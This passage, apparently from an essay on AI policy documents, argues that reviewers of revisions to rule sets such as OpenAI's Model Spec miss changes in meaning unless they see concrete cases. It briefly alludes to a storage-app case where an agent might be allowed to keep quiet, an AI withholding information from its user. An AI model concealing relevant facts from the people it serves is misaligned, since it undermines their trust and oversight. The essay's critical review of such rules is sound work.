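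Even careful reviewers can miss a change in meaning. Mowshowitz had a full comparison, noted that OpenAI had moved or reworded many passages, and chose to concentrate on what looked new and important. That is a sensible use of time, but a reviewer who does this can overlook a reworded passage where one word changes how binding a rule is. Similarly, a reviewer who reads in the release notes that an edit "clarifies" a rule may not look for cases where the edit reverses the rule's outcome.

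Reviewers would judge revisions better if they saw cases that the revisions affect. The people who rated He and colleagues' revised principles might have rejected more of them if they had seen such cases. Similarly, a reviewer of the October 2026 Model Spec who sees only "root" replaced by "user" has little basis for judging the change, while one who reads about the storage app can immediately say whether OpenAI should allow the agent to keep quiet.
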